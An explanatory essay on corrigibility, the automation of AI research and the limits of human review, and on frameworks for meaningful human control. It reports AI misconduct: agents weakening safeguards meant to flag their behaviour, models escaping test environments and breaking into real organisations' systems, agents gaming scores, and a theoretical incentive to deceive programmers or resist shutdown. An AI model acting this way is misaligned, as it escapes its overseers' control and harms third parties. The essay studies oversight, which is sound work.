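# Keeping human correction meaningful when AI research outpaces human review

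## Corrigibility and the rise of automated AI research

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts and does not undermine human efforts to stop, change or redirect it. The usual starting point is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can stop the program and rewrite it, but the researchers doubted that this would stay true of a system able to plan at a human level or above.

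Suppose a system acts to maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. If its programmers replace that function with another, the system will stop pursuing the old one, and the outcome will score lower by the old function. Because the system judges the change by the function it has now, it has an incentive to prevent the replacement, if necessary by deceiving the programmers. This incentive doesn't depend on malice or a survival instinct, and it remains even if the system can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

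Soares and colleagues therefore call an agent corrigible only if it meets at least four conditions. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least notify the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any successor it creates must be corrigible too. That last condition looked remote in 2015, but it matters more now that AI systems help to build the next ones.

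Even a toy version of the problem turned out to be hard. The paper imagines an agent that acts, after which its programmers may press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent receives its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The size of that reward determines whether the agent gains by influencing the programmers. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 points, the shutdown reward is 2, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it can give up one point of work to talk the programmers out of pressing, cutting the chance of a press to 10 per cent, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it does. With a reward of 20, it gains by alarming them into pressing. A reward of 10, equal to the most that ordinary work can bring, removes both incentives, because the agent expects 10 points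 however likely a press is and gains nothing by giving up points to change the odds. But an agent with nothing to gain or lose from a press has no reason to repair a broken button, so the third condition is not met. The paper ends without a proposal that demonstrably meets all its conditions.

### Narrow and broad corrigibility

Two years later, Paul Christiano (2017), a researcher in AI alignment (making AI pursue what people intend), broadened the term considerably in *Corrigibility*. He wanted AI systems to help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about the AI's behaviour, avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions, and keep effective control of his resources. He noted that most earlier discussion had concerned narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch.

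Narrow corrigibility means accepting a correction when people issue one. Broad corrigibility also means working to keep people informed and able to correct the AI, without being asked. The 2015 definition is partly broad, since it includes a duty to report a broken off-switch, which is a duty to inform. But that duty covers only the safety equipment, while Christiano's covers whatever the AI is doing.

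Christiano also had a different picture of how an AI might become corrigible. He imagined an agent that follows its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preferences that it turn off when the overseer presses "off" and that it not lie to the overseer. This approach doesn't require a delicate balancing of rewards. An agent with even a rough model of what the overseer wants can predict that the overseer would like that model to improve, so any system that starts out nearly corrigible should help people make it more corrigible. Christiano called this a basin of attraction.

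Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, has resisted this. By Christiano's account, he objects that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme or unforeseen ways once it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Yudkowsky would rely only on a solution simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano expected AI to learn corrigibility from human supervision of its reasoning, though he granted that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of the learning itself.

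### What an automated researcher does

An automated researcher is an AI agent that carries out research tasks such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing up results. In practice it is a language model with access to code, computers and often other agents, working for hours at a stretch. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) categorises the work of the company's agents using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases. These are deciding what to work on, designing the idea and its engineering, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them to colleagues. OpenAI's agents did more in every category in August 2026 than in January. Code was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably. High-level planning was still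 a minimal part of the agents' output.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which the company asked a group of its Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with agents working in parallel and tried again. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

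People chose the problem, though, and wrote the scoring rubric. The method also failed to carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. The second caveat matters more here, because people could not have learned it from the score of 97 per cent and had to think of trying the method elsewhere.

The subject of that experiment was chosen deliberately. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with AI capabilities, and that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. The reasoning is that if AI speeds up capabilities research, it should speed up alignment research too. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI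 aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

Automating alignment research requires people to trust the AI whose trustworthiness they are studying. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this circularity in an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, but the same essay calls for slowdowns because no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. People could still use the work of an AI they do not fully trust if checking a piece of alignment research takes much less effort or skill than producing it. Much of the dispute is about whether it does. The worry has some practical basis, since OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards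 meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The companies have published a good many numbers, and no two of them measure quite the same thing.

Running time is the crudest measure of how much research agents do. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's runtime as a day. Before June, agents had totalled fewer workdays than people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October. Kahn describes the August figure as three days of research output for each human day, which overstates it, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still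 adds a full day to the count.

OpenAI reports success rates for tasks grouped by how long a person would need to complete them. In the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A November update used a revised method that counted only tasks agents finished without intervention. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks finished this way rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent. EconoTimes also reports success rates of 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

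The interventions let a person look at unfinished work and see that it is going wrong, so they are not only a defect for the next model to fix. As models succeed more often without help, these checks become rarer, and we can't tell from the success rate what has replaced them.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company uses a separate index to measure the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.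 The index weights tasks by human working time. It relies partly on ratings that Claude generated, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the increase over six months is harder to dismiss.

None of this shows that research as a whole is moving faster. The best outside evidence on that is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.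 METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain.

That estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Because the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, it is unclear how far the finding extends to messier work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers also have to take some of the case on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

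Still, Anthropic's own statements also suggest that AI is accelerating research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had written in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

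### Corrections that nobody issues

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. One of its employees describes days when everything breaks and admits, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

An agent can be perfectly corrigible in the narrow sense and leave this person no better off. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues against the optimism that Christiano's picture encourages. Engineers improve a design by noticing a fault, understanding it and fixing it, and a corrigible AI lets them repeat this process safely, but only for faults they can see. The essay compares the task to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake but must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can fix the leaks and drag that show up on the lake, but not the flaws that the lake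 doesn't reveal. The essay concludes that building advanced AI this way is nearly certain to fail. That conclusion rests on personal estimates of how many hidden flaws a design could contain, and the essay concedes that hunting for such flaws may lead one to overcount them. The narrower point, that people cannot ask for the repair of a flaw they have not noticed, does not depend on those estimates.

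People sometimes catch the errors in AI-generated research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Correction worked there, in a field where anyone who checks can see that a sign is wrong. Errors in most AI research are harder to recognize. Suppose that an automated researcher mislabels part of a dataset, and that thirty later experiments use it. The agent would stop if told to, and would relabel the data and rerun all thirty experiments if asked. But the results look reasonable, so nobody asks, and the agent's willingness to accept correction does nothing to fix the error.

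## What a correction needs besides an AI that accepts it

The researchers with the mislabelled dataset lack only the knowledge that the labels are wrong. The general worry about correcting automated research is likewise that people may not know when something is wrong, and it rests on four claims.

1. People correct only the faults they know about.
2. They learn of a fault either by reviewing the work or through some other signal, such as an accident, a failed replication or a complaint from outside.
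3. The output of automated researchers grows faster than people's capacity to review it.
4. The other signals are weak, or they arrive after later work has come to depend on the fault.

If all four hold, people will learn of a shrinking share of the faults. Narrow corrigibility helps only after someone issues a correction, so it will eventually provide little protection.

The claim that people correct only what they know about has an exception. A laboratory can stop a whole research programme on a bad feeling, without knowing of a specific fault, and narrow corrigibility protects that power too. But stopping repairs nothing, and people still have to find out what to change before they restart. The claim that people learn of faults through review or some other signal is true almost by definition, since "some other signal" covers everything except review. The argument therefore depends on two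 empirical questions, how fast output grows and how good the other signals are, and the answers could differ between laboratories.

### How much ten thousand agents write

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how far AI output could exceed what humans can review. He supposes that 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), which comes to roughly a trillion (10¹²) tokens a day. He compares this with 1,000 researchers who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they would read roughly 100 million (10⁸) words a day, averaged over the week. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read.

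Several assumptions raise this figure. The speed of 1,000 tokens a second comes from an Nvidia test of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, on the company's Blackwell chips. Lermen also assumes that computing power never sits idle, because another agent uses it whenever one waits for an experiment to finish, and that enough is left over to run all the experiments. He counts a token as a word, which exaggerates a little because many words take more than one token. The assumption that people read for 40 hours a week lowers the figure, since few people at a laboratory could spend that long doing nothing but reading.

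OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with a real laboratory. Lermen's agents work around the clock, so they put in 42 hours for every hour his researchers work. At OpenAI, that ratio was 3.1 in mid-August 2026. If OpenAI's agents wrote at Lermen's speed whenever they were running, they would produce about 740 times what the staff could read. They presumably spend much of that time waiting for code to finish, but even at a tenth of the speed they would produce about 74 times what the staff could read.

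A more serious doubt is whether tokens are the right thing to count, since most of what an agent writes is intermediate work, such as reasoning, commands, and code that it tries and discards. Heads of research don't read this kind of work from their staff either. If one token in 1,000 ends up in finished code, results and reports, Lermen's agents produce about a billion tokens of finished work a day, ten times what his readers can manage. If one in 10,000 does, the readers can just keep up. The result depends on this share, which Lermen doesn't estimate.

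The more comfortable interpretation has two problems. First, 250 words a minute is a reading speed, and checking takes longer. A reviewer who has to decide whether a statistical test suits the data may spend an hour on a page that takes two minutes to read. Second, reviewers can't always ignore the intermediate work, because an agent that cheats on a benchmark may submit a clean table of results and leave evidence of the cheating only in its log. The ratio of 10,000 is a fair estimate of how little of the agents' activity people could watch directly, but it is probably much too high as an estimate of how far review falls short.

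Lermen expects the ratio of agents to readers to grow. Worldwide AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents grows at the same rate and the number of readers stays at 1,000, the ratio rises from 10,000 in September 2026 to about a million in September 2030. The projection leaves out software improvements, which would let the same chips run more agents. It also assumes that laboratories choose to use their new computing power for more agents rather than for, say, larger experiments. Still, the growth matters more than the starting level. Readers who can just keep up with the finished work today would face a hundred times as much in four years, unless the finished share fell as fast as the total rose.

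People could read summaries instead of the full record, and Lermen thinks they will have to. But when a summary is 10,000 times shorter than the record, what the reader sees depends on what the AI chose to include.

### Three ways in which review fails

A fault can get past review because nobody reads the work, because the reviewer doesn't pay attention, or because the reviewer pays attention but doesn't understand what is wrong.

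Some laboratory staff say they no longer read the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing that he barely looks at raw code any more. A pseudonymous colleague of his writes that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, and now have no choice but to ask another copy of the model to read it. These remarks come from only two people and may not be representative. Even where staff have time to read, Lermen expects their attention to fade, because people who watch a reliable machine stop double-checking once the first few results come out right. Attentive reading also fails when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to see the flaw.

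The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Hiring more reviewers gets more work read, but it won't make an inattentive reviewer pay attention, and it does little to catch a flaw that none of the available reviewers could recognise.

The losses also multiply. In an invented example, people read 5 per cent of the work, give half of that their full attention, and recognise 40 per cent of the flaws in what they read attentively. Out of 1,000 flaws, 50 are in work that someone reads and 25 are in work that someone reads attentively. Reviewers recognise 10 of those, or 1 per cent of the total.

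Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and people point out 10 of them. An AI that accepts every correction repairs all 10, while one that resists half repairs five. Perfect corrigibility therefore gains five repairs and leaves the other 990 flaws in place. With a perfectly corrigible AI, doubling the amount that people read would gain 10 more. This comparison favors reading because it treats all flaws alike. If the five corrections that the AI resists concern its own goals, they may matter more than all the other flaws.

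The multiplication assumes that flaws are as common in the work people read as in the work they don't, and equally easy to recognise whether or not anyone reads closely. Neither is likely to hold exactly. Reviewers choose what to read, and if the 5 per cent they pick contains 30 per cent of the flaws, they find 6 per cent of all flaws instead of 1. A single flaw may also offer several chances of discovery. The mislabelled dataset was used in thirty experiments, and with a 1 per cent chance of discovery in each, the chance that somebody notices at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. But this calculation assumes the thirty chances are independent, and a reviewer who finds one of the results plausible will probably find the other twenty-nine plausible too.

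*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes AI research look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain resemble the ones people miss. If so, reviewers who recognise 40 per cent of the errors in human work would recognise a smaller share in AI work. Laboratories could measure the recognition rate directly by planting errors, such as a wrong sign or test data leaked into the training data, in analyses they have already verified. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this, but cautions that it measures detection only of the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

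### When review falls behind for good

An overloaded week does little harm if a quiet one follows. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) analyses what happens when the overload persists. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each one requires, and C the reviewer time available. People can review everything properly only if V × L ≤ C. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and the incoming work needs 110, ten hours of work carry over every week. After a year the backlog is 520 hours, a wait of more than five weeks, and it keeps growing as long as inflow exceeds capacity.

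Institutions seldom let a queue grow like that. Naito argues that they keep approving work at the usual rate and spend less time on each item. They approve some items in batches with hardly a look, and judge others by the submitter's reputation. The institution seems from outside to function as before, but its oversight is nominal, meaning that it would not change the outcome if something were wrong.

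The institution's records may not show the change, because they include only the errors reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 items, 100 of which contain an error, and catch 60 of the errors. The volume then triples, and the hurried reviewers catch only one error in five. They still catch 60, but out of 300. The log looks the same, though missed errors have risen from 40 to 240.

Hiring helps less than one might expect. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed number of staff, the load overtakes capacity at the time t that solves

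(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

Here g is the yearly growth of the load, s is initial capacity divided by initial load, and a is the number of reviewers added each year as a share of the original staff. A laboratory that starts with twice the reviewers it needs (s = 2), adds half the original number every year (a = 0.5), and sees its load double every year (g = 1) runs out of capacity after two years. If it starts with four times the reviewers it needs and still adds half its original number each year, it lasts about three years and five months. With the first staffing plan and a load that doubles every two years, it lasts six years.

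Naito developed this argument for patent offices, courts and journals, which let anyone submit work and don't control how much arrives. He calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. He excludes cases such as a hospital whose medical staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload. A laboratory also controls its workload, since it decides how many agents to run, so the mathematics applies to it only if it keeps running agents faster than it can check them.

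The claim that a laboratory's output will outgrow human review is a prediction about what its managers will choose. Anthropic writes that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. A company with this problem can wait for its reviewers, ask less of them, or give part of their job to AI. Waiting is the hardest option to defend when competitors are close behind.

### Objections

The head of a laboratory with 500 researchers doesn't read all their code, and nobody concludes that she has lost control of the laboratory. She can check a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits give a good chance of finding at least one failure. Their audits test whether staff understand their own work, but the arithmetic applies to any random sample. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If 5 per cent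 would fail, it takes 90. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, these numbers don't depend on the total amount of work, so people can detect a widespread problem without reading more each year.

Rare faults take far more audits to find. If one item in 10,000 contains a serious fault, auditors need about 46,000 audits for the same 99 per cent chance of finding one. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only 40 per cent, they need 228 audits instead of 90. The comparison with managers is also weakened because, in a human laboratory, somebody wrote each piece of code and can usually explain it. Sampling can therefore give people some sense of the general quality of the work, but the argument still holds for rare, serious faults.

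Checking a result can also take much less work than producing it. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the faster program must still pass fixed correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anyone can verify the gain by running the program and timing it, provided the correctness checks cover everything that matters.

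AI can do part of the checking where no such test exists. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that searches published AI papers for objective mistakes, some of which might otherwise spread into later research. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which its engineers had missed, and found that an automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of them. Naito objects that people must verify an AI verifier as well. They can do this without checking every verdict, by testing it on cases whose answers they know, but it may still miss kinds of fault that the test left out.

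Whether review keeps up overall is an open question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and laboratories can monitor them more continuously than human staff would accept. Researchers freed from routine coding also have more time to review, although Chan and colleagues note that they may spend it making AI more capable. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to review and errors that are harder to notice, and by depriving people of the detailed knowledge they get from doing the work themselves. The paper proposes measurements but doesn't predict which effects will be larger.

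*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that good automated checking makes human skill at checking less valuable, so people have less reason to acquire it. More accurate models can also make more errors in total. In an example of Naito's, the volume of work triples while the error rate halves, so the number of errors rises by half. The claim that output outruns review looks weak for proofs, speedups and anything else with an easy, reliable test, but much stronger for questions such as whether a safety evaluation measures the right thing.

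Accidents and outsiders reveal faults too, including some serious ones in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the programmer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI, unaware that the agents were its own, contacted the company to ask about it. On 20 July, OpenAI understood what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed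 to act on them.

Soon after OpenAI found out, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model whose instructions described a simulation without internet access reached the real internet through a configuration error and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Stored transcripts had contained the evidence since then, and neither of the two victims Anthropic reached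 had noticed the break-in. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts by machine, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further case as severe.

Correction took hours or days in these cases, but discovery took about three months for the April incident and seven for the one from January. A break-in is also unusually easy to notice because, unlike thirty experiments with wrong labels, it has a victim who may complain. Even then, as Lermen points out, detecting misbehaviour doesn't show anyone how to fix its cause. Outside signals therefore work for dramatic faults, but they come too late if other research has already built on the fault, and they may never come for faults that are harder to notice.

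The most damaging objection to the argument is that it concerns only narrow corrigibility. A broadly corrigible AI would report its own faults without being asked, so people would not have to find them. Agents sometimes do this already. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, describes several runs in which agents reported errors in the operator's setup instead of exploiting them. Two agents, for instance, reported that a checking program crashed because someone had not filled in its placeholders. It also records four incidents in which agents gamed their scores. In two, the agents described the exploit in their reports before the operator found it in the scores.

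Daily reports from AI agents on the problems they know of needn't overwhelm reviewers. If 10,000 agents each filed one page a day, 1,000 reviewers would each have ten pages a day to read. The reports would give people an early signal that grows with the agents' output, which largely answers the concern that the other signals are weak or late.

The argument still holds when the AI doesn't recognise a fault or when its account of itself is unreliable. An agent that mislabels a dataset without noticing won't report the error, however willing it is to be corrected. In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning to explain the break-ins, saying that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, the company wrote that it should not have relied on that reasoning alone, because the reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated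 despite considerable evidence that it was real.

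## What makes human control meaningful

When people can't rely on an AI to report every fault, they can put a person in charge of its work, but that person may control very little. Governments and campaigners have argued about this problem since 2013 in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate.

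*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, introduced the term "meaningful human control". The British government had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but its defence ministry had written in a doctrine note that an aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors if its software applied the laws of war correctly. Article 36 replied that somebody sets a few parameters of every mission, so requiring human control in that minimal sense rules out almost nothing. It asked that the people who plan an attack have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, that a human operator start the attack with a positive action, and that the people responsible be accountable for the outcome.

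These demands apply to each attack separately. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, which the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic published with Human Rights Watch in 2016, states that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not in control. They also call for the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and for a chance to intervene in time. Depending on the system, "in time" may mean within picoseconds or days, and where people are too slow, another machine may have to intervene.

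States have not turned any of this into a treaty. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, notes that the United Nations expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The International Committee of the Red Cross still used the older phrase in November, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). That same week, parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

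### Tracking and tracing

The most careful definition comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They draw on a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. When people act through a machine, the machine becomes part of that process, so the process must meet both conditions with the machine included.

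The first is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. The test is whether the system's behaviour would change to match if the facts or people's reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but was tracking the wrong thing. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

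The reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators, as well as its operator. They can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and so does a laboratory that pursues a reckless goal through obedient agents.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, (a) what the system can do and what effects it may have, and (b) that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both parts. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then not under meaningful human control, even though each group meets one part of the condition.

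Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame afterwards. The two parts may weaken together. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash.

Corrigibility mostly helps with tracking, because a corrigible AI changes course when people give it reason to. A broadly corrigible AI also makes tracing easier by keeping people informed, but it can't meet the tracing condition for them, because tracing depends on what some person understands.

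### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer can do that only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
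- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do what the role requires.

The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. What they call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody acts on, do not count as causal power. Self-control includes attention, which a normal person loses if the job is dull enough. A person can also have unfitting intentions without malice. For example, a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair hiring has conflicting roles, as does a head of research responsible for both safety and a release date.

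In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, two terms that are often used interchangeably. They define control as operational and happening before or while a system runs, while oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight often detects them, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to be more careful next time. An alarm that calls a human overseer can prevent a failure only if the overseer can then use a control, such as a switch that stops the process.

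Manheim and Homewood's most important requirement is that somebody can detect failures. They doubt that people can meaningfully oversee AI's changes to complex code in real time, because even the developers of such code often don't understand what a change will do. They conclude that meaningful supervision may not be possible for some systems.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not automatically include a laboratory's research agents, but it is a useful standard for them. In the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the system's provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

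- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

This list mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. A provider can comply fully even if the overseer approves everything without reading it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but little in the Act addresses whether they have fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. That gap would matter in a laboratory where the fault is a mislabelled dataset.

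### Three research directors

Suppose three directors each run an identical programme in which agents look for better ways to train AI models. All three are honest and formally accountable, and nobody at their laboratories understands the work better than they do.

The approver gets a summary of every result and has thirty seconds to accept or reject the result. The agents discard whatever she rejects. At 250 words a minute, she can read 125 words about each result, and she decides on 960 results in an eight-hour day.

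The planner reads only the roadmap, which lists the questions the agents will work on, and the headline results for each question. When the results disappoint him, he changes the roadmap, and the agents follow the new one.

The guard has a button that stops everything at once. It works, but she receives no information about the research.

| Criterion | Approver | Planner | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
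| Adequate information on each decision | No | No | No |
| Positive action for each decision | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| Chance to intervene in time | Yes, for thirty seconds | Only after results come in | Yes, but no way to know when |
| Tracking | Depends on the agents | Direction yes, methods depend on the agents | Depends on the agents |
| Tracing | No | No for methods | No |
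| Causal power | Over each result | Over direction | Only to stop everything |
| Epistemic access | Very little | Goals and headline results | None |
| Self-control | Doubtful after hundreds of decisions | Yes | Doubtful, with nothing to watch |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detection of failures | Obvious ones | Those that make results disappointing | None |
| Article 14 | (d) | Part of (d) | (e) |

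None of them passes every test, and their ranking depends on the test. The approver does best by Article 36's criteria, because only she takes a positive action on every result. The Harvard clinic considers it inadequate to steer only overall operations, as the planner does. But the approver also resembles Roff and Moyes's operator who presses the button when the computer prompts. If the quality of the research collapsed, she would notice only what shows in 125 words, and the guard would notice nothing. The planner would eventually see poor results and change direction.

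In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the approver and the guard have controls but lack the knowledge to use them, while the planner does oversight and uses the roadmap as his control. His method still has a serious weakness, because he responds to disappointing results and can miss errors that make results look good. If wrong labels in a dataset make a useless training method look good, the approver accepts the result, and the planner leaves the roadmap alone or even gives the method more agents.

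The sharpest conflict is between tracking and tracing. Suppose the agents notice the wrong labels themselves, drop lines of work that the laboratory would think too dangerous, and change their plans when its priorities change. The programme then satisfies tracking, because it responds to the relevant human reasons under any of the three directors, even the guard. But it fails tracing if the methods have become so intricate that no one at the laboratory can understand what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that such a system is not under meaningful human control, however intelligent and responsive it may be.

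Even when a laboratory is getting what it wants from its agents, it must be able to verify that they track people's reasons, which is harder when nobody understands the system. The wolf classifier also gave its owners what they wanted for as long as the photographs kept their usual backgrounds. If the agents really do track people's reasons, there is some force to the objection that it would be perverse to prefer a worse programme that somebody understands, but the laboratory has to know that they do.

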